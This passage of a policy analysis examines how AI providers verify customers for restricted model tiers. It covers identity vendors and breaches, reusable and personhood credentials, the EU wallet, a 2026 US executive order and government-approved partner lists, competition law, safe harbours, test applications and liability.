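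- **Relay** answers one question, such as whether someone is over 18. The company receives only the answer, and Persona deletes the data behind it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions these products in its verification instructions. Connect would give a second provider the most evidence, but it could put another copy of the customer's passport in that company's files. Relay would protect privacy best but leave investigators with almost nothing to examine if the customer later attacked someone.

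Leonard, a product manager at Persona, writes that 25–35% of users give up when a company asks for an ID and selfie, and says this is because they have already done it elsewhere. He is promoting a product that solves this problem, and some of those users may object to showing ID at all. But if he is even partly right, reusing checks would help strict providers lose fewer honest customers, so they would have less reason to relax their checks.

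### Breaches of identity data

Vendors and other contractors that hold identity documents are attractive to thieves. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that an administrator's login details for AU10TIX, a verification company used by TikTok, Uber and X, had been online for more than a year. The login gave access to names, dates of birth and images of identity documents. AU10TIX said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

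In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor, which wasn't Persona, used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages. Appeals create this risk because somebody has to look at the documents. Anthropic's staff view the documents on Persona's platform without copying them, which avoids creating a second collection, but an attacker who stole a staff member's login might still be able to see them.

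OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify customers, so a single breach there could expose data from both companies' customers. Using separate vendors would limit the damage from each breach but give thieves more places to attack, and a large vendor can probably afford better security than a small one. Stolen documents also help criminals pass other companies' checks. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that malicious actors can buy photographs of people holding up their passports.

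### How a reusable credential works

Reusable credentials can avoid most of this copying. An issuer checks a fact about someone and signs a statement confirming it. That person, the holder, keeps the signed statement, usually in a wallet app on a phone. A relying party, here an AI provider, checks the signature and decides what to do with the information.

Suppose a tester at the Portuguese security firm wants to prove that she works there, holds a certificate in offensive security and is an adult. She could do so without sending a passport scan:

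1. Her employer, the certification body and the Portuguese state each check their own records and sign a credential. Each credential contains the same public key, and the matching secret key never leaves her phone.
2. The provider asks for the three facts and sends her wallet a random number.
3. The wallet shows her the request. If she approves it, the wallet sends the facts with the issuers' signatures, and signs the random number with her secret key.
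4. The provider tests the issuers' signatures and hers. A thief who had copied the credentials but didn't have her phone couldn't sign the new number.
5. The provider checks that the credentials haven't expired and that no issuer has revoked them.

The shared key matters because without it, she could combine her own employment credential with a colleague's certificate.

The state's credential also contains her name, address and date of birth. Hiding these without invalidating the signature, as the wallet has to do, is called selective disclosure. In one common method, the issuer hashes each attribute aᵢ with a random value rᵢ to get hᵢ = H(rᵢ, aᵢ), then signs the list of hashes h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. To prove only that she is over 18, the wallet sends the signed list, the attribute "over 18" and its random value. The provider recomputes that hash and looks for it in the list.

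Without the random values, the provider could guess her date of birth, just as it could guess the phone number behind a simple hash. The issuer also has to include "over 18" as a separate attribute, because this method can only reveal a date of birth in full.

A credential can remain valid after the facts behind it change. If the tester left the firm, her employer would have to revoke her credential by adding it to a published list, unless it was set to expire after a few days. Short-lived credentials are safer if employers forget to revoke them, but the employer's system has to keep renewing them. An issuer that revokes a credential should state whether the holder's circumstances changed or the original check was faulty.

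A valid signature proves who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. For example, a criminal's company could sign an employment credential for anybody. The provider must also still judge whether the tester should have a particular capability, because a credential can't settle that.

### The EU wallet and mobile driving licences

The most ambitious system of this kind is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an optional app that will store people's identity cards, driving licences and education records. Every member state is supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but most will be late. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European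 Commission is still developing the certification requirements.

The two counts differ partly because some countries have launched unfinished wallet apps. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, some outside the EU, listed three wallets in production in late October, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. It lists Denmark's app as live, although the app doesn't yet have all the functions of an EU wallet. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*).

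AI providers don't have to accept the wallet yet. Public services must accept it from the end of 2026, and private companies that are regulated businesses or "more influential" service providers must do so from the end of 2027, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from RIA, Estonia's information-systems authority. Whether an AI company is covered will depend on how EU law classifies its services.

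Mobile driving licences work in a similar way. An international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, lets a holder prove their age without showing the rest of the licence. Verifiable Credentials, a more general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common format for many kinds of signed statement, including degrees and professional certificates. It could therefore cover the tester's qualification as well as her identity. The standard doesn't specify which issuers to trust, so providers would still need to agree on which certification bodies to accept.

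### Company identifiers

For organisations, the closest equivalent is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI). The Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to financial transactions. The vLEI adds a chain of signatures. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, authorises issuers, who sign credentials for companies. A company can then authorise credentials for people who act on its behalf.

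This would help with a weakness of business-registry checks, which is that anyone can copy a company's public entry. A provider could follow the signatures from a representative back to the foundation and confirm that the company had authorised that person.

The public database behind the codes also records parent companies, using accounting rules that generally treat the company in control as the parent. In the earlier example of a Singapore firm owned through Luxembourg, it would probably list the Beijing company as the ultimate parent. But companies can decline to report a parent for certain reasons, and the database doesn't list individual owners. A three-person testing firm may not have a code and would have to pay for one.

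OpenAI and Anthropic don't currently list any of these credentials as acceptable evidence. Both companies refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs, which seems to rule out the EU wallet. Neither includes the vLEI in its instructions for organisations, though a company could presumably mention its code in an application. To accept a signed credential, a provider or its vendor would need software that checks the signature instead of photographing the screen.

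### Bans without names

The signed list of hashes is the same each time the tester uses her credential, so two providers that compared records could tell that they had the same customer, even if neither knew her name. Protection against this is called unlinkability. Her wallet could use a different copy of the credential each time, but *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that the credential then grows with the number of uses it has to cover. Some newer designs let the wallet randomly alter the signature while keeping it valid, so that even issuers and relying parties that pool their records can't connect two uses.

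Complete unlinkability would make bans useless, because a banned customer could return with the same credential and look like a new customer. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, propose a compromise called a personhood credential, which proves that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service.

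One way to create such a pseudonym is to compute N = F(k, s), where k is a secret in the person's credential and s is the name of the service. The wallet proves that N came from a valid credential without revealing k. A person always has the same N at Anthropic, so a ban there would last. They have a different N at OpenAI, and the two companies can't link the two values.

Personhood credentials would therefore make it harder for barred customers to return to the same provider, which is the best-documented way they regain access. The credentials would not make it any harder to move to another provider, since a customer banned by Anthropic would arrive at OpenAI under a pseudonym with no record of the ban.

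Providers could change this by using the same value of s. A customer's ban for trying to make a bioweapon could then apply at every provider, but the providers could also combine everything else they knew about each pseudonym. It would be better to keep separate pseudonyms for ordinary accounts and use a common one only for restricted cyber and biology tiers. That would affect far fewer people, who have already agreed to closer checks. Bans from ordinary accounts would still not carry over to other providers.

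Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company can decide who may have a credential. This weakens the limit on accounts, because one person could get a credential from each issuer. With four issuers and one account allowed per credential, one person could open four accounts, and a pool of 5,000 accounts like Alibaba's would need credentials from at least 1,250 people.

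### Lending, selling and losing credentials

Those 1,250 people might be willing to sell. Adler and colleagues would require holders to prove periodically that they still control their credentials, but someone could pass that test and then hand over the account again. Oskar van Deventer, in an early reply on a W3C mailing list, asked whether to limit credentials to perhaps two uses an hour and ten a day. That might slow someone who lends a credential to many services, but it wouldn't stop a reseller who uses it once to open an account and then shares the account with a dozen customers. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such limits work only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and automated agents can't generate it.

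*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes building a similar system on the identity data in EU wallets. Each person could have up to a fixed number of identities on a site during a set period. Someone who rented one out would have fewer left to use, which would discourage renting without preventing it. The proposal acknowledges that it excludes people without such a wallet, including residents of non-EU countries. A government could also stop someone from getting new identities by revoking the identity data in their wallet. If AI providers depended on this system, a government could use it to cut off a dissident's access to all of them.

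*One wallet, 27 systems* (Euronews, 2026) reports that digital rights groups also object on privacy grounds, warning that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. On the W3C list, Daniel Hardman (2025) said he shared another member's worry that websites will increasingly demand government ID. He called this his main concern about the personhood paper, though he didn't think the credential it described was bad in itself.

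*Differential Trust* (2026) notes that services accepting anonymous credentials avoid the liability of managing identities but may be unable to hold individual users accountable for abuse. After a cyberattack, a provider could give investigators the customer's pseudonym and prompts, but perhaps not a name. With only a pseudonym, the provider also couldn't check the customer against a sanctions list, the way OpenAI checks new sign-ups.

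*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg et al., 2026) describes personhood credentials to which holders can add attributes such as their age or institution. Such attributes would come closer to what the tester needs, but an institution's name doesn't identify the employee. Personhood credentials therefore seem best suited to ordinary accounts, where they could limit mass sign-ups without requiring everyone to show a passport. Restricted tiers should still require a name, though it could come from a signed credential.

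### When every provider relies on the same check

A shared check also changes the effect of mistakes, as a common eligibility decision does. If three providers rely on one check instead of three independent ones, fewer dangerous applicants gain access anywhere, but those who do can use all three providers' models.

Providers could also combine the approaches. For example, a shared identity check might stop 80% of dangerous applicants, and each provider's own review might stop 75% of the rest. Each provider would then stop 95% overall, because only 5% (20% × 25%) would pass both checks. The table compares this arrangement with the other two, assuming that each provider also stops 95% of dangerous applicants under those.

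| Arrangement | Gets in somewhere | Gets in everywhere | Approvals per 100 dangerous applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 14% | 0.01% | 15 |
| One shared check | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| Shared identity check, separate reviews | 12% | 0.3% | 15 |

The total number of wrongful approvals is the same in every case. If an attack needs only one model, the shared check is clearly better. But under a shared check, an attacker banned by one provider can continue at the other two without passing another check, so providers that share approvals also need a way to warn one another.

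In these figures, each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, but some weaknesses work every time. If a criminal found a kind of fabricated video that always defeated one vendor's face check, anyone who learned the method could pass until the vendor fixed the flaw. With three vendors, the method might give access to only one provider, although criminals would have three systems to search for flaws. Criminals would also have reason to put much more effort into defeating a vendor that served every provider.

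OpenAI and Anthropic may already run this risk because both use Persona, yet honest customers still have to verify twice. Letting customers reuse a verification result would spare them the second check and add little to this particular risk, as long as each provider still reviewed applicants for restricted models itself.

### Liability for another company's check

Suppose provider A verifies a penetration tester and provider B accepts the result. The tester turns out to be an impostor, who uses B's model to attack a hospital. The hospital might sue B, and B might try to recover any damages from A.

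Under American law, a bank may rely on another financial institution's identity check, and Leonard presents Connect as a way to support this. The bank isn't responsible for the other institution's failure if the reliance was reasonable and the other institution is federally regulated, has to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and certifies each year under a contract that it is doing so. In the EU and Britain, a bank that relies on another's check generally remains responsible for it.

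The American rule wouldn't protect AI providers, because they aren't banks and no financial regulator supervises how they check customers. Courts would instead apply ordinary contract and negligence law. They might ask whether B knew what A had checked, and whether B ignored warning signs it had seen itself.

Vendors leave much of the responsibility with their clients. Under Persona's controller policy, the client decides how to use a verification result. Under its processor policy, US residents waive the right to bring class actions, and the waiver can cover disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable. If a court enforced the waiver, a customer whose passport scan leaked after an Anthropic check might have to sue Anthropic individually rather than in a class action.

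Issuers of credentials can face stricter rules. EU law makes companies that provide trust services, such as issuing signed statements of someone's qualifications, liable for damage they cause intentionally or through negligence. A company with the higher "qualified" status has to prove that it wasn't at fault. This liability gives an issuer a strong reason to check the tester's certificate properly, but not to take responsibility for what she does with an AI model.

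Providers could divide liability in a similar way by contract. A would pay if it hadn't carried out the checks it promised, and B would remain responsible for deciding what the customer could do and for monitoring them. If A had to cover every loss, it would have little reason to let B reuse its checks, and B would have less reason to be careful. If A never had to pay, it might not spend enough on checks that other companies depended on. B could pay A a small fee for each result it reused, which would help A insure against its share of the risk.

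## Who could set and enforce a common standard

Contracts between providers can settle who pays when one relies on another's faulty check, but they bind only the companies that sign. A standard for all the leading providers needs someone to write it and someone to detect violations and act on them. The candidates are an industry body, a standards body, a national government and a group of governments.

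### Four candidates

| | Authority | Coverage | Technical knowledge | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Only what members agree to | Its members, all large American companies | Highest, since members run the checks | To its members |
| Standards body, such as NIST | None over private companies, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Anyone who chooses to use it | Strong on identity, less experienced in vetting AI customers | Public drafts and comments |
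| National government | Can compel, if a statute allows it | Companies within reach of its law | Has classified intelligence, but needs the companies' data | Courts, legislature and voters, if the process is public |
| Agreement between governments | Depends on each government's own laws | Potentially the widest | Varies by country | Indirect |

An industry body could start soonest, because its members see customers' applications and know which forgeries have fooled them. The payment-card companies founded a joint council in 2006 to write security rules for card data. Each card network requires its business partners by contract to follow those rules, and AI providers could likewise write a common minimum into their resellers' contracts. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members already exchange information about threats, answers to companies that compete with some of their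 own customers, so a small security firm that thought an entry condition was meant to keep it out would have nobody neutral to complain to.

NIST consults the public on its drafts, so the firm could object before the rule took effect. NIST has also worked with the providers under agreements that gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements concern models, not customers. To write good vetting rules, NIST would need the providers' records of fraudulent applications, but it can't force companies to hand them over.

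A national government can set and enforce a common standard if its legislature passes a law. The US government could reach most of the leading providers, and it has intelligence about hostile groups that no company has, but getting that intelligence to a provider's reviewers is harder. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of an OpenAI policy proposal, points out that using classified intelligence to evaluate models would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. Using it to evaluate customers would require them too.

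Several governments together could cover more providers, though so far they have agreed mainly on principles. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It is a diplomatic statement and doesn't bind companies. Such an agreement can acquire force, as has happened in banking. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes recommendations on customer checks. The recommendations aren't legally binding in themselves, but countries write them into national law, inspect one another and publicly list those that fall short. Banks treat business from listed countries as riskier, so ignoring the recommendations is expensive. That system took many years to build, whereas the tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic have changed several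 times within a single year.

One body could write the standard and another could enforce it. NIST seems best suited to write the definitions and the list of accepted evidence, using fraud data from providers, but only a government can compel a provider that refuses to take part. In 2026 the US government helped choose individual customers before anyone had published rules for choosing them.

### Executive Order 14409

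President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a group of agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The process has three steps:

1. The agencies test a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
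2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property apply.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

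The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. It is also milder than a draft from May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners three weeks, the public would wait 51 days.

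The order provides little of a standard for vetting customers. Its test measures only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking. The order gives a purpose for choosing partners but sets no conditions for becoming one. The closest it comes to setting conditions is a separate instruction to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a hospital left off the list couldn't sue on the basis of the order.

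### Customers chosen with the government

Officials were influencing customer lists before the framework existed. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers on 26 June, it admitted roughly 20 and didn't name them, according to O'Brien. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying it had started with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean that officials approved each name or only that they saw the list. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

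Later that month, CNBC's sources said the administration was now dictating who could use the companies' new models. The partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. In early August, roughly 100 organisations had access and nobody had published the eligibility criteria, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

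The agencies finished the framework around the same time, but the White House chose not to release it. Axios learned some of the contents from people who had heard about them at White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for the result.

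None of this shows how an organisation can become a trusted partner. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

The largest providers know more about the White House's secret AI review framework than others outside government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments to the White House, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cites Politico. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the secrecy favours big companies and reports that a coalition of groups from the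 left and right wants the document published.

The government's role in choosing customers may have shrunk since the summer. Anthropic's October rules mention government review only for its highest cyber tier. But the companies might consult officials about other customers without mentioning it in their rules.

### Reasons and objections

The government argues that more capable models create new national-security problems, which companies and agencies have to handle together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents early access as a way for trusted partners to strengthen their cybersecurity. It also says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is hard to reconcile with an unpublished list of about 100 organisations. Still, there is a good argument for some government role.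 A provider can check a company's registration and its testers' certificates, but it may be unable to discover that the company is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

Critics on both the left and the right think the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion. Both cite the June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, since any provider that later received a request knew what had happened to Anthropic. Lawyers read the executive order differently. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* finds that it gives the government no veto over launches, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that lacked plausible statutory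 backing. Both readings can be right, because a government with no legal veto can still get its way when a provider prefers a two-week delay to a dispute.

Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected to appointees deciding company by company who gets access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly approving one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it under secret criteria.

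On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would classify models as risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. De Mooy wants similar protections, including published criteria for access and written explanations for developers. She accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep the technical tests secret. She compares this to export controls on encryption, which for decades had public thresholds, such as key length, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The comparison works even better for customers than for models, because publishing a rule that partners must run critical infrastructure and log their use doesn't reveal to an attacker which flaws a model can find.

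### What existing laws require

The main laws on frontier AI leave customer vetting largely to the providers. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing it. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they have done so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter includes staging access to a model by limiting the API to vetted users as an example of a suitable measure. It doesn't specify how to vet them, and a provider can choose other measures if they are adequate for the risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act's rules on these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

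California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also disclose any general restrictions on its use. The law doesn't require them to identify customers or run a trusted-access programme. But if a developer promised in its framework to open a dangerous capability only to vetted users and then skipped the vetting, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a developer some reason to make its promises about vetting vague.

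New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it has no separate duty to vet customers.

Bills in the US Congress have also focused on models. De Mooy describes the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a set of duties on transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. The Congressional Research Service also lists a civil-rights bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. None of these duties concerns which customers a provider may accept.

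Providers disagree about how much power a government should have. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make evaluation by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compulsory, but Khan explains that CAISI couldn't block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A government would face the same choice in enforcing a vetting standard. If its agency could only publish findings, it could embarrass a careless provider but not stop it. If the agency could also close a provider's cyber tier, doing so would cut off every honest customer in that tier.

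### Why a joint refusal is riskier than a common minimum

Competition law limits what providers can agree among themselves, because they compete with each other and with some of their customers. Suppose a start-up sells a code-scanning product that runs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and competes with Google's CodeMender. One provider suspects the start-up of breaking into a client's network, and all three agree not to serve it. The agreement would shut down the start-up's product and so remove a competitor to Google. Even if the suspicion were correct, a court would want to know who benefited from the agreement.

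In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but they can condemn a joint refusal to deal almost automatically when powerful companies use it to cut a competitor off from something it needs. A safety motive isn't a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses.

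A published minimum that each provider applies independently is much safer. The providers never discuss the start-up, and each remains free to accept it. The start-up can read the conditions and try to meet them. Some risk remains if a competitor manipulates the standard. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people connected to one manufacturer used its boiler code to cast doubt on a rival's safety device. A minimum that accepted only expensive accreditations, even though cheaper evidence was just as good, could draw a similar complaint from small testing firms.

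EU law takes a similar approach. The Commission's guidelines treat a standard as normally harmless to competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. An agreement that made the minimum compulsory would fail the last condition. It could still be lawful, but the providers would have to justify it in more detail.

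Private matching followed by a separate review lies between the two. It identifies a particular customer to a competitor, but each provider decides on its own how to respond. The legal risk would grow if the reviews always ended in a ban, or if providers complained to one another about customers they had kept.

An informal request from officials wouldn't protect providers that agreed on a joint refusal. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that companies are not immune just because officials knew about their scheme and tacitly accepted it. OpenAI's limited release in June 2026 was different because OpenAI was responding to the government and didn't need an agreement with its rivals. US law generally protects companies that lobby the government together, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did when they commented on the draft framework.

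### What a safe harbour would cover

A safe harbour protects companies from legal claims as long as they stay within stated limits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law, created one for exchanging information about cyber threats. That protection expressly excluded boycotts and exchanges of customer lists, and a shared exclusion list could resemble either. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The US emergency-management agency used the act to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

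A safe harbour written for customer verification could protect providers that:

- agree on minimum evidence, identity checks and account security;
- tell one another about customers banned for a few serious kinds of misuse, using a fixed set of details;
- use a match only to start a review, and decide the result alone;
- make a report in good faith that proves wrong, and correct it promptly.

An American safe harbour should not cover prices, sales, product plans, or any promise to refuse a named customer. If a customer is so dangerous that nobody should serve them, a government can impose sanctions, which every provider under its jurisdiction must follow and which the customer can challenge in court. The safe harbour wouldn't override European data-protection law, so providers would still need a lawful reason to share the details of a tester in Lyon.

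### Audits and test applications

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

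These audits mostly cover how models behave. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor already inside each company could also examine customer vetting, but would need a standard to apply. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, in which auditors would test whether a company follows its own framework. Under that proposal, a provider whose only written rule was to "review applications carefully" could pass easily.

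There are also too few qualified auditors. OpenAI's proposal depends on certified private assessors who don't yet exist. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent. This seems even more likely for customer checks, because governments already employ people who detect forged documents.

An audit of files can show that a reviewer skipped a step, but it can miss a convincing forgery because the file looks complete. Independent assessors could test whether forgeries get through by submitting applications from invented people and companies. The US Government Accountability Office has used this method on public programmes. In 2014 its investigators applied for subsidised health insurance under 12 false identities and obtained it for 11.

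Suppose a provider approves 5% of impostors who apply for its highest cyber tier. If assessors sent it 60 false applications, they would have a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. If the provider approved only 1% of impostors, they would need about 300 applications for the same chance. Anthropic limits its top tiers to specialised teams, so a reviewer might notice hundreds of unfamiliar applicants. Assessors would have to spread the test over many months or accept a less precise answer.

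Assessors should also submit honest applications, including some from small firms and from countries with unfamiliar documents. Otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone. Assessors would need the provider's consent or legal authority, since using a forged passport is a crime, and they should close any account they obtain without using the model for dangerous work. The results would give providers reliable evidence about one another's checks, which an assurance game requires.

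### Insurance, procurement and liability

An insurer could require providers to meet a common minimum standard before covering them, or charge lower premiums to those that did well in the tests. This would work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as claims from companies attacked by someone using a stolen key, because the insurer could learn from past claims which checks reduce them. Insurers have no past claims from an AI-assisted pandemic to learn from. If one caused $1 trillion of damage and the provider's assets and insurance came to $100 billion, the provider and its insurer could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so the provider's premium would give it far too little reason to prevent one.

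Governments can also set conditions as customers. WilmerHale expects that the executive order's voluntary terms may well become part of procurement standards and contracts over time. Requiring any company that sells AI to the US government to meet a minimum standard for vetting customers would affect most of the large American providers without a general licensing law. It wouldn't affect a provider that didn't want government business. The government could also use the requirement against a company in an unrelated dispute. The Center for American Progress points to the Defense Department's attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a conflict between them. A published condition that applied to every bidder would be harder to use this way than a decision about a single company.

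Liability would apply even to providers that sell nothing to the government. Khan considers it the backstop that would give real consequences to a federal framework's other duties, but notes that OpenAI's proposal offers only one principle on liability, that there should be no blanket safe harbour for severe harms. A common minimum standard would help courts turn that principle into a rule. If an impostor used a restricted model to attack a hospital, the hospital could compare the provider's conduct with the standard. It would still have to prove that better vetting would have prevented the attack, which would be difficult if the impostor could have got the same help from other models.

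Meeting the minimum shouldn't be a complete defence, because an industry that writes its own standard may set it too low. American courts have long recognised this problem. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole industry might have been careless.
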